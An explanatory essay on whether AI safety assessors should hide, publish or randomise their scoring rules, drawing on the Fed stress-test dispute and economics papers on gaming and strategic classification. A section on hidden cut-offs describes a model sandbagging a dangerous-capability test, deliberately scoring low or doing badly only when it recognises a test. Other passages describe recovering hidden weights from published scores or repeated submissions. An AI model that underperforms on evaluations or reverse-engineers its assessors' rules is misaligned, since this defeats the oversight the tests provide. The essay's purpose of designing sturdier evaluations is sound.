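Barr's dissent adds several drawbacks to that list. Banks will object to whatever raises their requirements and say nothing about whatever understates their risks, so each round of comments can push the test only toward lower requirements. They may also focus on satisfying the Fed's models and neglect their own risk management. Once the Fed has published a model, it can't make it secret again. Barr argued that the board should have asked whether disclosure was a good idea before releasing the details, which the Fed put online alongside the proposal.

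An assessor of AI safety can keep its rule secret at first and publish it later, but once the rule is public, the assessor can regain secrecy only by writing a new one.

Barr also calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion across the banks. That figure measures the effect of more lenient models, not of publishing them. The staff expected changes to the revenue model to help offset the increase, leaving overall requirements about the same. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the banks' own estimates. Nobody estimated how gaming would affect capital, and Barr pointed out that the proposal had not tried to, even though it accepted that gaming would increase.

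The public had until 21 February 2026 to comment, and six trade groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sent a joint letter the day before (SIFMA, 2026). Two senior Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters, urged the Fed to withdraw the plan and overhaul its models before the 2027 tests (Traders Union, *U.S. lawmakers urge Fed to rescind bank stress test changes*). Warren had already objected to an earlier proposal to make requirements steadier from year to year, arguing that a stress test should not give banks certainty (Banking Dive).

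The Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep capital requirements at their existing levels until 2027 while it considered the comments. It still ran a test in 2026, but did not use the result to update the requirements. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this the stagnation he had predicted. The delay may be a one-off result of changing systems, but it shows how a promise to consult can delay an assessor's response to new information.

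The Fed's critics also cite the earlier stress-test model for the US mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Before the 2008 financial crisis, their regulator had to publish the model and take comments on changes. According to a study Guynn discusses, this slow and costly process left the model out of date on the eve of the crisis. Guynn instead blames a weak regulator. Either way, the model failed because it was old, and the example provides little evidence about whether banks or mortgage companies gamed it.

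Most of this evidence concerns consultation, and an AI assessor could publish its current rule while reserving the right to change it at any time without consulting anyone. The Fed chose a middle course in which it must consult only on material changes. In the proposal, a change to the models counted as material if it would move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by at least 0.1.

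The board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will now seek comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the package to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Barr again voted against the reforms, saying they would significantly weaken the test.

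The final rule also settles which models the Fed will use in the 2027 test. Nobody can measure how much banks game the disclosed models until banks have had time to respond to them, so the detailed predictions made during the long dispute remain untested.

Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr's own alternative was to stop setting capital levels directly from the test results. The Bank Policy Institute rejected this as poor policy and inconsistent with the law. A similar approach for AI could use a secret rule to decide which models need a closer look and a public rule to decide which ones pass. Developers would then have less reason to work out the secret rule, and a model it wrongly flagged would be investigated rather than blocked from launch.

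### How an unknown rule can deter useful work

Leitner and Williams modelled the dispute mathematically. A bank chooses between a safe asset, which always passes the test, and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its own model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from it only if its value in a crisis is high enough. If the bank chooses the risky asset, it passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a cut-off. Otherwise it must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost for failing. The cut-off is always public, and Leitner and Williams ask whether the regulator should also reveal its estimate before the bank chooses.

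If the regulator reveals a passing estimate, the bank takes the risky asset even when it knows that the regulator has overrated it. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to consider its chance of passing, *q*. Let *u* be its gain from holding the asset and *c* the cost of failing. The bank goes ahead only if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss:

q × u ≥ (1 − q) × c, which is the same as q ≥ c / (u + c)

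With a gain of 1 and a cost of 3, the bank needs a 75% chance of passing. The table illustrates this with invented chances.

| Risky asset | Good for society? | Chance of passing a hard test | Chance of passing an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% | 97% |
| Fair | Yes | 60% | 80% |
| Poor | No | 30% | 45% |

Under the hard test, secrecy deters the bank from buying the poor asset, but also from buying the fair one, which society wants it to buy. If the regulator lowers the cut-off, the bank buys the strong and fair assets and still avoids the poor one, because a 45% chance isn't enough. If the regulator revealed its estimates, the bank would buy the poor asset whenever the estimate was above the cut-off. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can set the cut-off freely always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

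However, the regulator can sometimes do better by disclosing a little than by keeping everything secret. Suppose the bank gains 9 from the risky asset if it passes and loses only 1 if it fails. It will then go ahead even if its chance of passing is only 10%. To deter it by secrecy alone, the regulator would need a cut-off so high that many good assets would fail too. Announcing only whether its estimate is high or low may work better. After a "low" the bank expects to fail and holds back, so the regulator can use a less extreme cut-off. But after a "high" the bank takes some risks that it shouldn't.

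Suppose an AI developer can train its model to admit when it has broken an instruction. The admissions make real failures easier to catch, but a hidden rule might count every admission as a failure. The developer's current model already passes. If the new one passes too, the developer gains 1. If it fails, the developer loses 3 through a delayed launch and has to go back to the old version. A developer who thinks the new model has a 60% chance of passing will drop the work, even if the assessor would have welcomed it.

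The comparison with banks is imperfect because Leitner and Williams's bank always wants the risky asset, whereas safety work may bring a developer little commercial benefit. If the gain is only 0.2, the developer needs a chance of almost 94% before it will risk the new training method. Secrecy therefore discourages the least profitable safety work first. A developer that gains nothing from the work won't do it under either policy, unless a public rule gives it credit.

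Making the test easier is also a less attractive remedy in AI. A regulator can tolerate a few overrated loans, but an assessor who fears that a model could help someone build a weapon may be unwilling to lower the standard. The assessor could instead keep the weight given to each score secret but answer particular questions, for example by saying that admissions of failure don't count against a model. That would remove the developer's reason to drop the work and reveal almost nothing about how to exploit the rule.

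Differences between developers weaken the case for secrecy further. Leitner and Williams show that full disclosure beats full secrecy if banks differ enough and the regulator must use the same cut-off for all of them. A cut-off low enough to reassure the most cautious bank is then too low to restrain the boldest. AI developers differ in how much they would lose from a delay and how keen they are to launch, so an assessor with a single pass mark could easily face this problem.

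### What a hidden cut-off achieves

Suppose a model can score 80 on a dangerous-capability test and knows that a score of 50 or more will lead to restrictions. By sandbagging, it can score 49, which looks like an ordinary result for a weaker model.

Suppose the assessor hides the cut-off, and the only information available to the model is that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 70. A score of *x* in that range has a (70 − x)/40 chance of falling below the cut-off. For a score of 49, that is only 52.5%. The model has to score 34 or lower for a 90% chance, and 32 or lower for 95%. At 34, it is hiding 46 points of ability, compared with 31 at a score of 49.

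The larger gap helps only if the assessor has other evidence of what the model can do, such as its results on related tests or the scores of earlier versions. If the previous version scored 45, a new score of 49 looks like modest progress, while 34 is a surprising decline. Suppose the assessor predicts scores from related tests, and the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. An honest model would fall at least 31 points short of the prediction about 2% of the time, but at least 46 points short only about 0.1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the figures are 15% and 6%, so neither shortfall would be strong evidence of dishonesty.

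Hiding the cut-off therefore makes good independent evidence more powerful but can't replace it. If a model also scores very low on the related tests, the assessor loses the comparison that would have exposed it. Commercial pressure to look capable doesn't prevent this if the model does badly only when it recognises a test.

Secrecy also harms honest developers. A model that truly scores 45 would pass under a known cut-off of 50. If the cut-off is hidden, the model's developer can only estimate a 62.5% chance of passing, and can't tell whether to spend money on extra safeguards before launch.

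### How a secret rule leaks

Both benefits depend on the rule staying secret, but each published result reveals something about it. Suppose an assessor publishes component scores and a combined score but hides the three weights. Everyone knows that the combined score is a weighted sum and that the weights sum to 1. One model scores 80, 60 and 40 on the components and 66 overall. Another scores 60, 80 and 70 on the components and 68 overall. Anyone can then calculate that the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

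Call the first two weights *a* and *b*, so that the third is 1 − a − b. The two results then give two equations:

- 80a + 60b + 40(1 − a − b) = 66, which simplifies to 40a + 20b = 26
- 60a + 80b + 70(1 − a − b) = 68, which simplifies to a − b = 0.2

Substituting *b* = *a* − 0.2 into the first equation gives 60*a* = 30, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as in the earlier worked example. Anyone who reads the two results can work this out without submitting a model. For a weighted sum of *n* components, *n* − 1 results are enough to work out the weights, as long as none of them repeats information from the others, so a rule with 22 weights would take only 21 results.

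Rounding the two combined scores to whole numbers would have hidden little, because a reader could still determine each weight to within about 0.04, which is enough to see that refusals count most and sabotage least. Letter grades would hide much more. If scores from 65 to 79 earn a B, both models get a B, and weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 would fit the grades as well as the true ones. More complicated formulas can be even easier to recover. The EU dashboard's formula has a single weight for capability, so if the dashboard hid that weight but published the safety, capability and combined scores, a reader could calculate it from one model's results.

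An assessor could also keep the component scores private. But developers can often reproduce these scores by running the same public tests on their own models. Several developers could then pool their results, as the volunteers in Germany tried to do with credit scores.

A developer who can submit many versions doesn't need the algebra. If it raises only the refusals score by one point and the combined score rises by half a point, it has found the weight on refusals. Pass-or-fail verdicts also reveal the rule, but more slowly. To find a cut-off hidden between 30 and 70, a developer can submit a version that scores 50, see whether it passes, then try the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Five verdicts narrow the range from 40 points to 1.25. A developer would probably not risk five public verdicts for this, but might use five confidential trial runs.

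The banks' experience suggests that leakage matters in practice. The economist Mark Flannery opposed further disclosure by the Fed partly because banks could already predict their required capital fairly well, so they would benefit little. Guynn quotes him but disagrees, because the public would benefit too. But if the banks could already predict their results, secrecy prevented less gaming than its defenders hoped. It did keep the details from academics and journalists, who had neither the banks' data nor a reason to spend millions imitating the Fed's models.

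### Limiting what each submission reveals

The simplest defence is to limit how often a developer can submit. Another is to reveal less after each submission. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, proposes a way to do this in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and see how well these match hidden answers. By submitting repeatedly, entrants can fit their predictions to those answers without getting any better at the task.

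This takes no skill. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an entrant could submit 400 sets of random guesses, reverse every answer in the sets that scored below half, and then take the majority answer to each question. The resulting set would score about 69%, even if the entrant hadn't read any of the questions. This works because each score gives a little information about the answers, and the majority vote combines the information from all 400.

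Blum and Hardt's method gives an entrant a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so most random guesses reveal almost nothing. With ordinary feedback, the leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. Blum and Hardt prove that under their method the error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the same increase barely changes it.

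Their guarantee covers hidden answers, not hidden weights, but the method would slow down a developer probing a rule. Suppose the assessor in the worked example reports a new combined score only if it has risen by more than 5 points. The developer can no longer learn a weight by changing a component by one point. It has to raise the refusals score by more than 10 points, or the sabotage score by more than 25, before it sees any change.

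The same figures show a serious disadvantage of coarse feedback. If a developer raises the sabotage component from 40 to 60, a large improvement, the combined score rises by only 4 points and the assessor reports no change. The developer may conclude that the work was pointless. Coarse feedback hides progress most on lightly weighted components, so it can steer developers towards refusals even if they never learn the weights.

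The assessor could avoid this by reporting the component scores in full and withholding the combined score until the final verdict. The developer would then see its progress on sabotage, but would have to decide for itself how much each component matters when choosing which version to keep. Withholding the combined score also makes it harder for a developer to game the rule unintentionally by keeping whichever version has the highest combined score. The developer could still guess the weights and choose versions using its own formula, but that formula would only approximate the assessor's.

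### Hiding the questions instead of the rule

Hiding the weights in the scoring rule makes it harder to choose which component to raise. Hiding the test questions guards against a different kind of gaming, in which a component rises without any improvement in the behaviour it measures. People often defend secrecy in AI testing by pointing out that models learn published questions, which is a good reason to hide the questions but doesn't by itself justify hiding the weights.

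In the worked example, a developer who knows the weights but not the questions can still concentrate on refusals and neglect sabotage. But it can't get the extra 28 points by drilling the model on the exact wording of the test, so it has to make the model refuse a wider range of harmful requests. If the assessor publishes the questions and hides the weights, the developer can drill the model on all three components. This takes more work, because the developer has to cover the lightly weighted components too, but the model could pass without becoming any safer.

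MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, publishes its grading rule but keeps its official test questions secret. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in 2024, tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and advice on weapons. Developers can practise on a separate set of prompts. The grading scale runs from "poor" to "excellent" and mostly depends on how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers compared with a reference system. A developer can therefore see what each grade requires but can't train on the official prompts.

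This arrangement preserves most of the benefits of publication. Outsiders can dispute the grade boundaries and notice when MLCommons moves them. They can't check whether the hidden prompts are fair or whether the benchmark scored individual answers correctly, so they have to trust MLCommons. The practice prompts may also be similar enough to the official ones that training on the practice set improves official scores.

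Guynn proposed a similar compromise in the stress-test dispute. He wanted the Fed to publish its models in full, but not the details of the sudden market shock that it applies to banks with large trading businesses. He thought the Fed could justifiably hide those until after the date on which it measured the banks' positions, because the test is meant to show how well banks withstand a surprise. For AI safety tests, this would be like publishing the combining rule but keeping the test questions secret until after the test.

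Hidden questions leak too, because an assessor who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the developer every question, and the developer may be able to store them. The assessor can forbid this by contract, run the model on its own machines or replace the questions after each use. Questions are also easier to replace than a rule. Using new prompts of similar difficulty doesn't change what a pass means, whereas changing a weight from 0.2 to 0.4 changes what developers have to achieve and makes their new scores hard to compare with their old ones.

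## The case for drawing the rule at random

Students who don't know what will be on an exam have to study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, trace this argument to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who applied it in 1830 to selection tests for the civil service. He reasoned that candidates who can't find out which part of the subject the examiners will pick need to be equally good at every part.

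In *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, Bevan and Hood (2004) made a similar case for hospital ratings. England's National Health Service gave its organisations star ratings based on targets such as waiting times. In the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities but learned exactly how the ratings would reflect them only about a week before publication. A new inspectorate then began publishing the list of targets during the year being rated, and some people wanted the full formula published before the year began.

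Bevan and Hood thought so much predictability would invite gaming, and suggested making the weights of the targets unpredictable. Their example, probably apocryphal, is a Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. If the manager didn't know whether inspectors would weigh the nails or count them, making only enormous ones would be risky. But the factory could still make some enormous nails and some tiny ones, and do tolerably well on either measure without producing a useful nail. Random weights spread effort across the measures, which helps only if the measures are worth improving.

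They also warned that managers who can predict too little become fatalistic and treat their assessment as a gamble, so they wanted randomness to be only one part of the system. An announced lottery limits the uncertainty. The assessor publishes several possible combining rules and the odds of each, then draws one after developers have submitted their models. Outsiders can check every rule on the list, but a developer that neglects a component can't be sure that the chosen rule will give that component a low weight.

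### Why a risk-averse developer spreads its effort

Ederer and colleagues model an agent who works on two tasks for a principal. The principal can measure the results, with some error, but can't see the effort. For AI safety, the principal would be the assessor, the agent a developer, and the tasks perhaps training a model to refuse harmful requests and training it not to sabotage its work. One task is easier for the agent than the other, and only the agent knows which. If *a* is its effort on the easier task and *b* its effort on the harder one, its total cost is

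cost = ½ × (a + λb)²

where λ (lambda) is how many times as much a unit of effort costs on the harder task. The principal wants both tasks done, and its benefit is

benefit = (δ × smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1)

where δ (delta) is at least 1 and measures how much the weaker task matters. Suppose λ is 1.5. For the same cost, the agent could put 10 units into the easier task and none into the other, or 4 units into each. If δ is 3, the principal gets 2.5 from the first choice and 4 from the second. If δ is 1, it gets 5 and 4, so it would rather the agent specialised.

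A public rule that pays equally for both results makes the agent work only on the task it finds easier. To make both tasks worthwhile, the principal has to pay 1.5 times as much for the harder one. But the principal doesn't know which task that is, and if it guesses wrong, it pays extra for the easier one. Letting agents choose between two public rules doesn't solve this, because each type of agent is tempted to choose the rule meant for the other. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of public rules of this kind can get both types to work on both tasks.

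In their lottery, the agent receives a fixed sum plus one of two amounts, each with a probability of one half:

- β × (result on task 1) + kβ × (result on task 2)
- β × (result on task 2) + kβ × (result on task 1)

Here β (beta) sets how strongly pay depends on results, and *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how much the less favoured task counts. If *k* is 0, only one task earns anything, and the draw decides which. If the agent works on both tasks, two equations determine its effort:

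a + λb = β(1 + k) / (λ + 1)

exp[rβ(1 − k)(a − b)] = (λ − k) / (1 − kλ)

The first equation gives the total effort, and the second gives the gap between the two tasks. In the second equation, exp[...] means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets, and *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk.

The gap is limited because unequal effort makes the agent's pay depend on luck. An agent that concentrates on the easier task earns less after a bad draw, meaning one that favours the harder task. An extra pound is worth more to it then, which is also when effort on the harder task pays best, so that effort works like insurance. The left-hand side of the second equation is the value of an extra pound after a bad draw divided by its value after a good one. When *k* is 0, the right-hand side is λ. If λ is 1.5, the agent therefore shifts effort towards the easier task until an extra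 pound is worth 1.5 times as much after a bad draw as after a good one. It stops there because the higher value of a pound offsets the harder task's extra cost.

The table applies the equations to an invented case in which λ is 1.5, *k* is 0 and β is 25, so total effort is always 10. An agent whose *r* is 0.01 would pay about 0.5 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 10. The last column shows how much more the principal must pay the agent to accept the risk of the draw.

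| Risk aversion (r) | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | Extra pay for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.10 | 3.94 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.97 | 3.35 | 2.0 |
| 0.002 | 8.87 | 0.76 | 10.2 |

Below about 0.0016, the agent ignores the harder task. The extra pay falls as risk aversion rises, because a more cautious agent balances its effort and so bears less risk.

The two rules also have to differ enough. If *k* is at least 1/λ, which is two-thirds in this case, the agent does better by working only on the easier task, whichever rule is drawn. A smaller *k* produces more balance, but it also makes pay depend more on a single result, including any error in measuring it.

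### When the lottery wins and when it loses

Ederer and colleagues find three situations where a well-designed lottery beats every public rule or menu they consider, if the principal cares enough about balance. In the first, the two tasks are almost equally easy for the agent. In the second, the agent is very risk-averse and the measurement errors are small. In the third, the errors are either very small or nearly identical on both tasks, so the principal loses little by relying mainly on one result. In each of these limiting cases, the principal does almost as well as if it knew which task the agent found easier. Calculations for less extreme cases show the same pattern, though the agent has to be more risk-averse for the lottery to win when the tasks differ more in difficulty.

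The lottery loses if any one of its three ingredients is missing:

- The principal knows which task is harder for the agent, so it can simply pay more for that one.
- The agent isn't risk-averse enough. It then works only on the easier task, and the draw adds risk without changing its behaviour.
- The principal doesn't value balance enough. In the model, this happens whenever δ is no larger than λ.

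Weak risk aversion is the most serious of these for AI. A small company whose survival depends on one launch may well pay to avoid an unlucky verdict. A large developer that releases several models a year can treat each verdict as one bet among many, and its shareholders can spread their risk further by owning other companies. Such a developer may choose whatever earns the most on average, in which case the random draw gives it no reason to insure itself against a bad verdict.

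The comparison also covers only public rules that add up weighted results. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the principal could use any formula, however complicated, some public formula would do as well as the lottery and cost less. They defend the lottery as simpler to describe and understand. That defence is weaker for AI assessments, because developers employ people who can understand a complicated formula.

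### The worked example as a lottery

In the original worked example, the developer passed by spending 28 units on refusals. Suppose the assessor now announces that it will pick one of two sets of weights on refusals, honesty and not sabotaging tasks, with an equal chance of each. The first set is the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The cut-off is 70 under both, and the assessor makes the draw after the developer submits its model.

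| Developer's choice | Cost | Refusals | Honesty | Not sabotaging | First rule | Second rule | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 56 | 50 | 0% |
| Improve refusals only | 28 | 88 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 55.6 | 50% |
| Make sure of a pass | 160 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 88 | 70 | 100% |

Guaranteeing a pass now takes 160 units instead of 28, yet the sabotage score is still 40. Under the second rule, raising the combined score by one point takes 5 units through refusals, 10 through honesty and 12 through sabotage. The developer needs 20 points and can get exactly that many from perfect scores on refusals and honesty. If the second set of weights were 0.2 for refusals, 0.2 for honesty and 0.6 for sabotage, each point would take 15 units through honesty and 10 through sabotage. Guaranteeing a pass would then take 180 units, and the sabotage score would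 rise to about 63. So to get a neglected component improved, one of the rules must make improving it take fewer units than gaining the same points elsewhere. A high weight alone doesn't ensure this.

The developer may not want to guarantee a pass. Raising its chance from 50% to 100% takes another 132 units, which is worthwhile on average only if a pass is worth more than 264. If a pass is worth 200, settling for a 50% chance leaves the developer with either a gain of 172 or a loss of 28, for an average gain of 72. Guaranteeing the pass leaves it with a gain of 40. It will do so only if it is risk-averse enough to prefer a certain 40 to the gamble.

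For this developer, the lottery is worse than publishing the second rule, under which any pass costs 160. The example meets the first of Ederer and colleagues' conditions for the lottery to lose, because the assessor knows the developer's costs. A second developer with the opposite strengths restores the case for the lottery. Suppose it scores 40 on refusals, 60 on honesty and 60 on sabotage, and another point costs it 6 units on refusals, 3 on honesty and 1 on sabotage. Under the second rule alone, it would pass for 28 by raising its sabotage score to 88 and leaving refusals at 40. Either rule on its own lets one of the two developers pass cheaply. Under the lottery, each developer's cheap route has only a 50% chance of passing.

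Drawing a rule at random at each step of training would achieve even less. Training normally pushes a model towards a higher average reward, so switching between the two sets of weights has roughly the same effect as always using their average (0.35, 0.3 and 0.35). Improving refusals would still be the easiest way to raise that reward, and varying the reward might even favour models that seek reward in whatever form it takes.

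### How retries undo the lottery

If a developer can resubmit a failed model for free and get a new draw, the 28-unit route almost always succeeds eventually. A model with a 50% chance of passing has a 75% chance of passing within two attempts, 97% within five and 99.9% within ten. As before, the developer gets a pass with refusals at 88 and the sabotage score unchanged.

Each failure might also cost the developer something, for example by delaying it a month. With even odds, the developer fails once on average before it first passes, so the cheap route costs an average of 28 units plus the cost of one failure. On these figures, a developer that minimises its average cost will choose the certain route only if each failure costs it more than 132 units.

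The assessor can instead make the first draw binding on later attempts. A developer that fails then knows it faces the second rule, and has to spend another 132 units to pass. Half the developers that prepare only for the first rule will still pass on the first attempt, but the other half can't get a different rule by trying again. The assessor has to decide when a revised model counts as a new one, since a developer could make a trivial change and ask for a fresh draw. It also needs to use one draw for all the versions a developer submits at the same time.

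Using several assessors creates the same problem. If approval from any one of them is enough to launch, and two assessors draw their rules separately, the easier route passes 75% of the time. The assessors would need to share a draw or agree not to approve a system that another has failed.

### Listing the rules without giving odds

An assessor can publish a list of possible rules without saying how likely each one is. In the version that Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, the assessor chooses one rule, announces a set that includes it, and applies the chosen rule once subjects have responded. Subjects prepare for the worst case, so they change their features only if they can pass under every rule in the set without too much effort. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of an employer who says that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or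 knowledge of algorithms, so that applicants have to prepare for both.

In the worked example, a developer that thought this way would ignore the 28-unit route because it doesn't guarantee a pass. It would spend 160 units if a pass was worth that much to it, and otherwise do nothing. Listing the two rules without odds would therefore deter more gaming than announcing even odds, as long as the developer did plan for the worst.

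How much an assessor gains depends on which part of the rule it leaves uncertain. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that uncertainty about the cut-off alone is equivalent to making gaming more expensive. Such uncertainty can reduce gaming, but it can't raise accuracy above the best that a fixed rule could achieve. In the earlier example of 100 models, those at 70 or above deserve to pass and drilling adds up to 10 points. Suppose the assessor sets the cut-off at 70 but announces only that it lies between 70 and 80. Developers of the models from 70 to 79 drill them up to 80 to be safe. The models from 60 to 69 can't reach 80, so their developers don't drill them and they fail. Every verdict is correct, but a public cut-off of 80 gave the same verdicts and led the same ten developers to pay for drilling.

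Hikri and Rosenfeld show that uncertain weights can give higher accuracy than any single weighted sum would achieve even if nobody gamed it. With one published set of weights, a developer can always make up for a weak component at a known rate. If the weights may vary, a model has to score reasonably well on several components at once to be rated safe under every possible set. Lopsided models then have to raise their scores more than balanced ones. This separates models in a way that no single weighted sum can, which makes the higher accuracy possible.

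The first test used invented data in which no single straight line could separate deserving from undeserving subjects. A rule that made no allowance for gaming got 62.9% of the verdicts right, and the standard approach of publishing one rule designed to account for gaming got 88.4%. A list of two rules raised this to 94.5%, and a list of three to 99.2%. With three rules, the assessor applied the same rule that had scored 62.9% when subjects knew it, so the improvement came from how the other two rules changed subjects' responses.

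A second experiment used overlapping bell curves instead of cleanly separated groups, with lists of up to seven rules. Accuracy generally rose as the list grew. The effort deserving subjects needed to make sure they passed fell at first and then rose moderately, so a list of intermediate length was best for them.

The third experiment used employment records from Alabama and simulated how people would respond to a rule that predicted who had a job from seven features, such as age and education. The assessor published a range for each weight. When Hikri and Rosenfeld's method chose the rule and the ranges together, accuracy rose as they allowed wider ranges, then levelled off because the method stopped using the extra width. When they designed a rule for full publication and widened the ranges afterwards, accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than chance on this data. An assessor who has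 designed a rule to be public should therefore not expect to improve it by later publishing ranges instead of exact weights.

Full secrecy was often not the best choice either. If the list of possible rules is so long that no result is safe under all of them, nobody changes anything, and the assessor applies an ordinary formula to unaltered results. A well-chosen shorter list does better because it encourages deserving subjects to adjust and discourages the others.

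All of this depends on subjects preparing for the worst, which Hikri and Rosenfeld assumed but didn't test on people or companies. Developers also remember past verdicts. Two of the rules in the three-rule experiment were only decoys, so after a few rounds developers would notice that the assessor always applied the third and start aiming at it. To keep the list credible, an assessor has to use every rule on it from time to time, which in practice turns the list into a lottery with odds that developers can estimate.

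### Random verdicts and noisy tests

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, use a simple example to show how randomness can improve accuracy. Half the subjects have a score of 1 and don't deserve to pass, and the other half have a score of 2 and do. A pass is worth 1 to a subject, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the assessor passes only those with a 2, everyone with a 1 raises it to 2 and passes too. Under any fixed rule, including passing everyone or failing everyone, only half the verdicts are correct.

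Now suppose the assessor passes everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1. Raising a score from 1 to 2 improves the chance of passing by only 50 percentage points. That improvement is worth 0.5, which only offsets the 0.5 a subject gives up to raise the score, so nobody raises it. The assessor is right about all the deserving subjects and half the others, which makes 75% of the verdicts correct. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove more generally that the best random rule is sometimes more accurate than the best fixed rule and never less accurate. It can't be less accurate because a fixed rule is a random rule with only one possible outcome.

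These results compare the best rules available to an assessor who knows how subjects will respond. They don't conflict with Ahmadi and colleagues' finding that an assessor who is still learning can make many more mistakes if subjects have to respond before the draw.

Noise in the test can replace the random rule. Suppose that, in Braverman and Garg's example, a subject whose true level is 1 scores 2 half the time by luck. If the assessor passes everyone who scores 2, undeserving subjects again have a 50% chance of passing without doing anything, and accuracy is again 75%.

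An assessor could add noise by testing models on a small random sample of questions. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, its score on 200 random requests will be within 3 points of 80 about two-thirds of the time. With 20 requests, that margin grows to 9 points. If the cut-off is 80, raising the true refusal rate by one point adds at most about 14 percentage points to the model's chance of passing the longer test, but only about 4 to its chance of passing the shorter one. The shorter test makes it much less worthwhile to drill a model for a small gain. It also makes small real improvements much less worthwhile, and some good models will fail by bad luck.

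Noise can also reduce unfairness between groups that differ in how easily they can game a test. Braverman and Garg consider two equally qualified groups of different sizes. When the assessor sets one cut-off to maximise overall accuracy, it judges the smaller group less accurately, whether that group finds gaming easier or harder. With enough noise, gaming is no longer worth the effort for anyone, and the assessor judges both groups equally accurately. In one of their examples, overall accuracy also rises. For AI, the two groups could be large developers that can add 15 points by drilling and small ones that can add only 5.

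### Proving that the draw was fair

A lottery works only if developers believe that the assessor will stick to it. In Braverman and Garg's example, once nobody has raised a score, the assessor could fail everyone who scored 1 and get every verdict right. If subjects expect this, they will raise their scores, and accuracy will fall back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that in their setting, whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one, the assessor can be even more accurate by breaking its promise to use that rule. They see noisy tests as a solution, because an assessor who never had the precise scores can't use them.

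Ederer and colleagues are less worried about commitment. In their model, the agent also balances its effort across tasks if the principal chooses the rule after seeing the results. The principal will then pick whichever rule pays the agent less, so the more the agent neglects one task, the more likely its pay is to depend mainly on that task. An AI assessor that chose the rule after seeing the results could always apply the one that gave a model its lowest score. But it could also choose a more lenient rule for a developer it favoured, and nobody could prove that it had. Developers who fail will therefore want evidence that the rule was drawn at random.

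A cryptographic commitment can supply it. The assessor uses a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. For two rules, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Before submissions open, the assessor secretly picks 0 or 1 at random, adds a long random password, and publishes the fingerprint of the two together.
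2. Each developer submits its model and publishes a fingerprint of the model's files, so that nobody can swap in another version later.
3. After the deadline, a source that neither side controls provides a second 0 or 1. For example, they could agree in advance to use whether the first ball in a particular national lottery draw is even or odd.
4. The assessor reveals its number and password, and anyone can check that they produce the published fingerprint. If the two numbers match, the first rule applies. If they differ, the second one does.

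Without the password, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of 0 and 1 and see which one the assessor had published. The lottery ball is also essential, because the fingerprint proves only that the assessor didn't change its number later, not that it chose the number at random. The assessor can't steer the outcome because it commits to its number before anyone can know the lottery result. An assessor who dislikes the outcome might still claim to have lost the password, so the published procedure should say that the developer may then choose the rule.

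If the assessor doesn't mind everyone learning the result as soon as the ball is drawn, it can leave out the secret number and use the ball alone to choose the rule. Committing to a secret number is useful if the assessor wants to keep the result private while it finishes testing, or if people suspect that someone could predict or influence the public draw. Neither version shows that the assessor measured the components correctly.

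### What random verdicts cost

Suppose two developers submit identical models that score 88, 60 and 40. If the assessor draws a rule separately for each, one can pass with 70 while the other fails with 55.6. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may forbid treating identical applicants differently, and even where the law allows it, the developer that failed would have an obvious complaint.

Using the same draw for every model submitted in a given round removes this complaint but makes it more likely that many models with the same weakness pass together. If ten developers all take the easier route, separate draws will pass five of the models on average, and the chance that all ten pass is about 1 in 1,000. With a shared draw, all ten pass half the time. An assessor who worries about many such models reaching the market together may prefer separate draws, despite the unfairness.

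A lottery also makes verdicts harder to compare over time. An unchanged model could score 70 one year and 55.6 the next because a different rule was drawn, and a buyer who sees only a pass and a fail will think it has become less safe. The assessor can largely prevent this by publishing the component scores and the combined score under every listed rule after the draw, so that only the verdict depends on luck. Buyers would then also see when a model had passed under one rule but would have failed under another.

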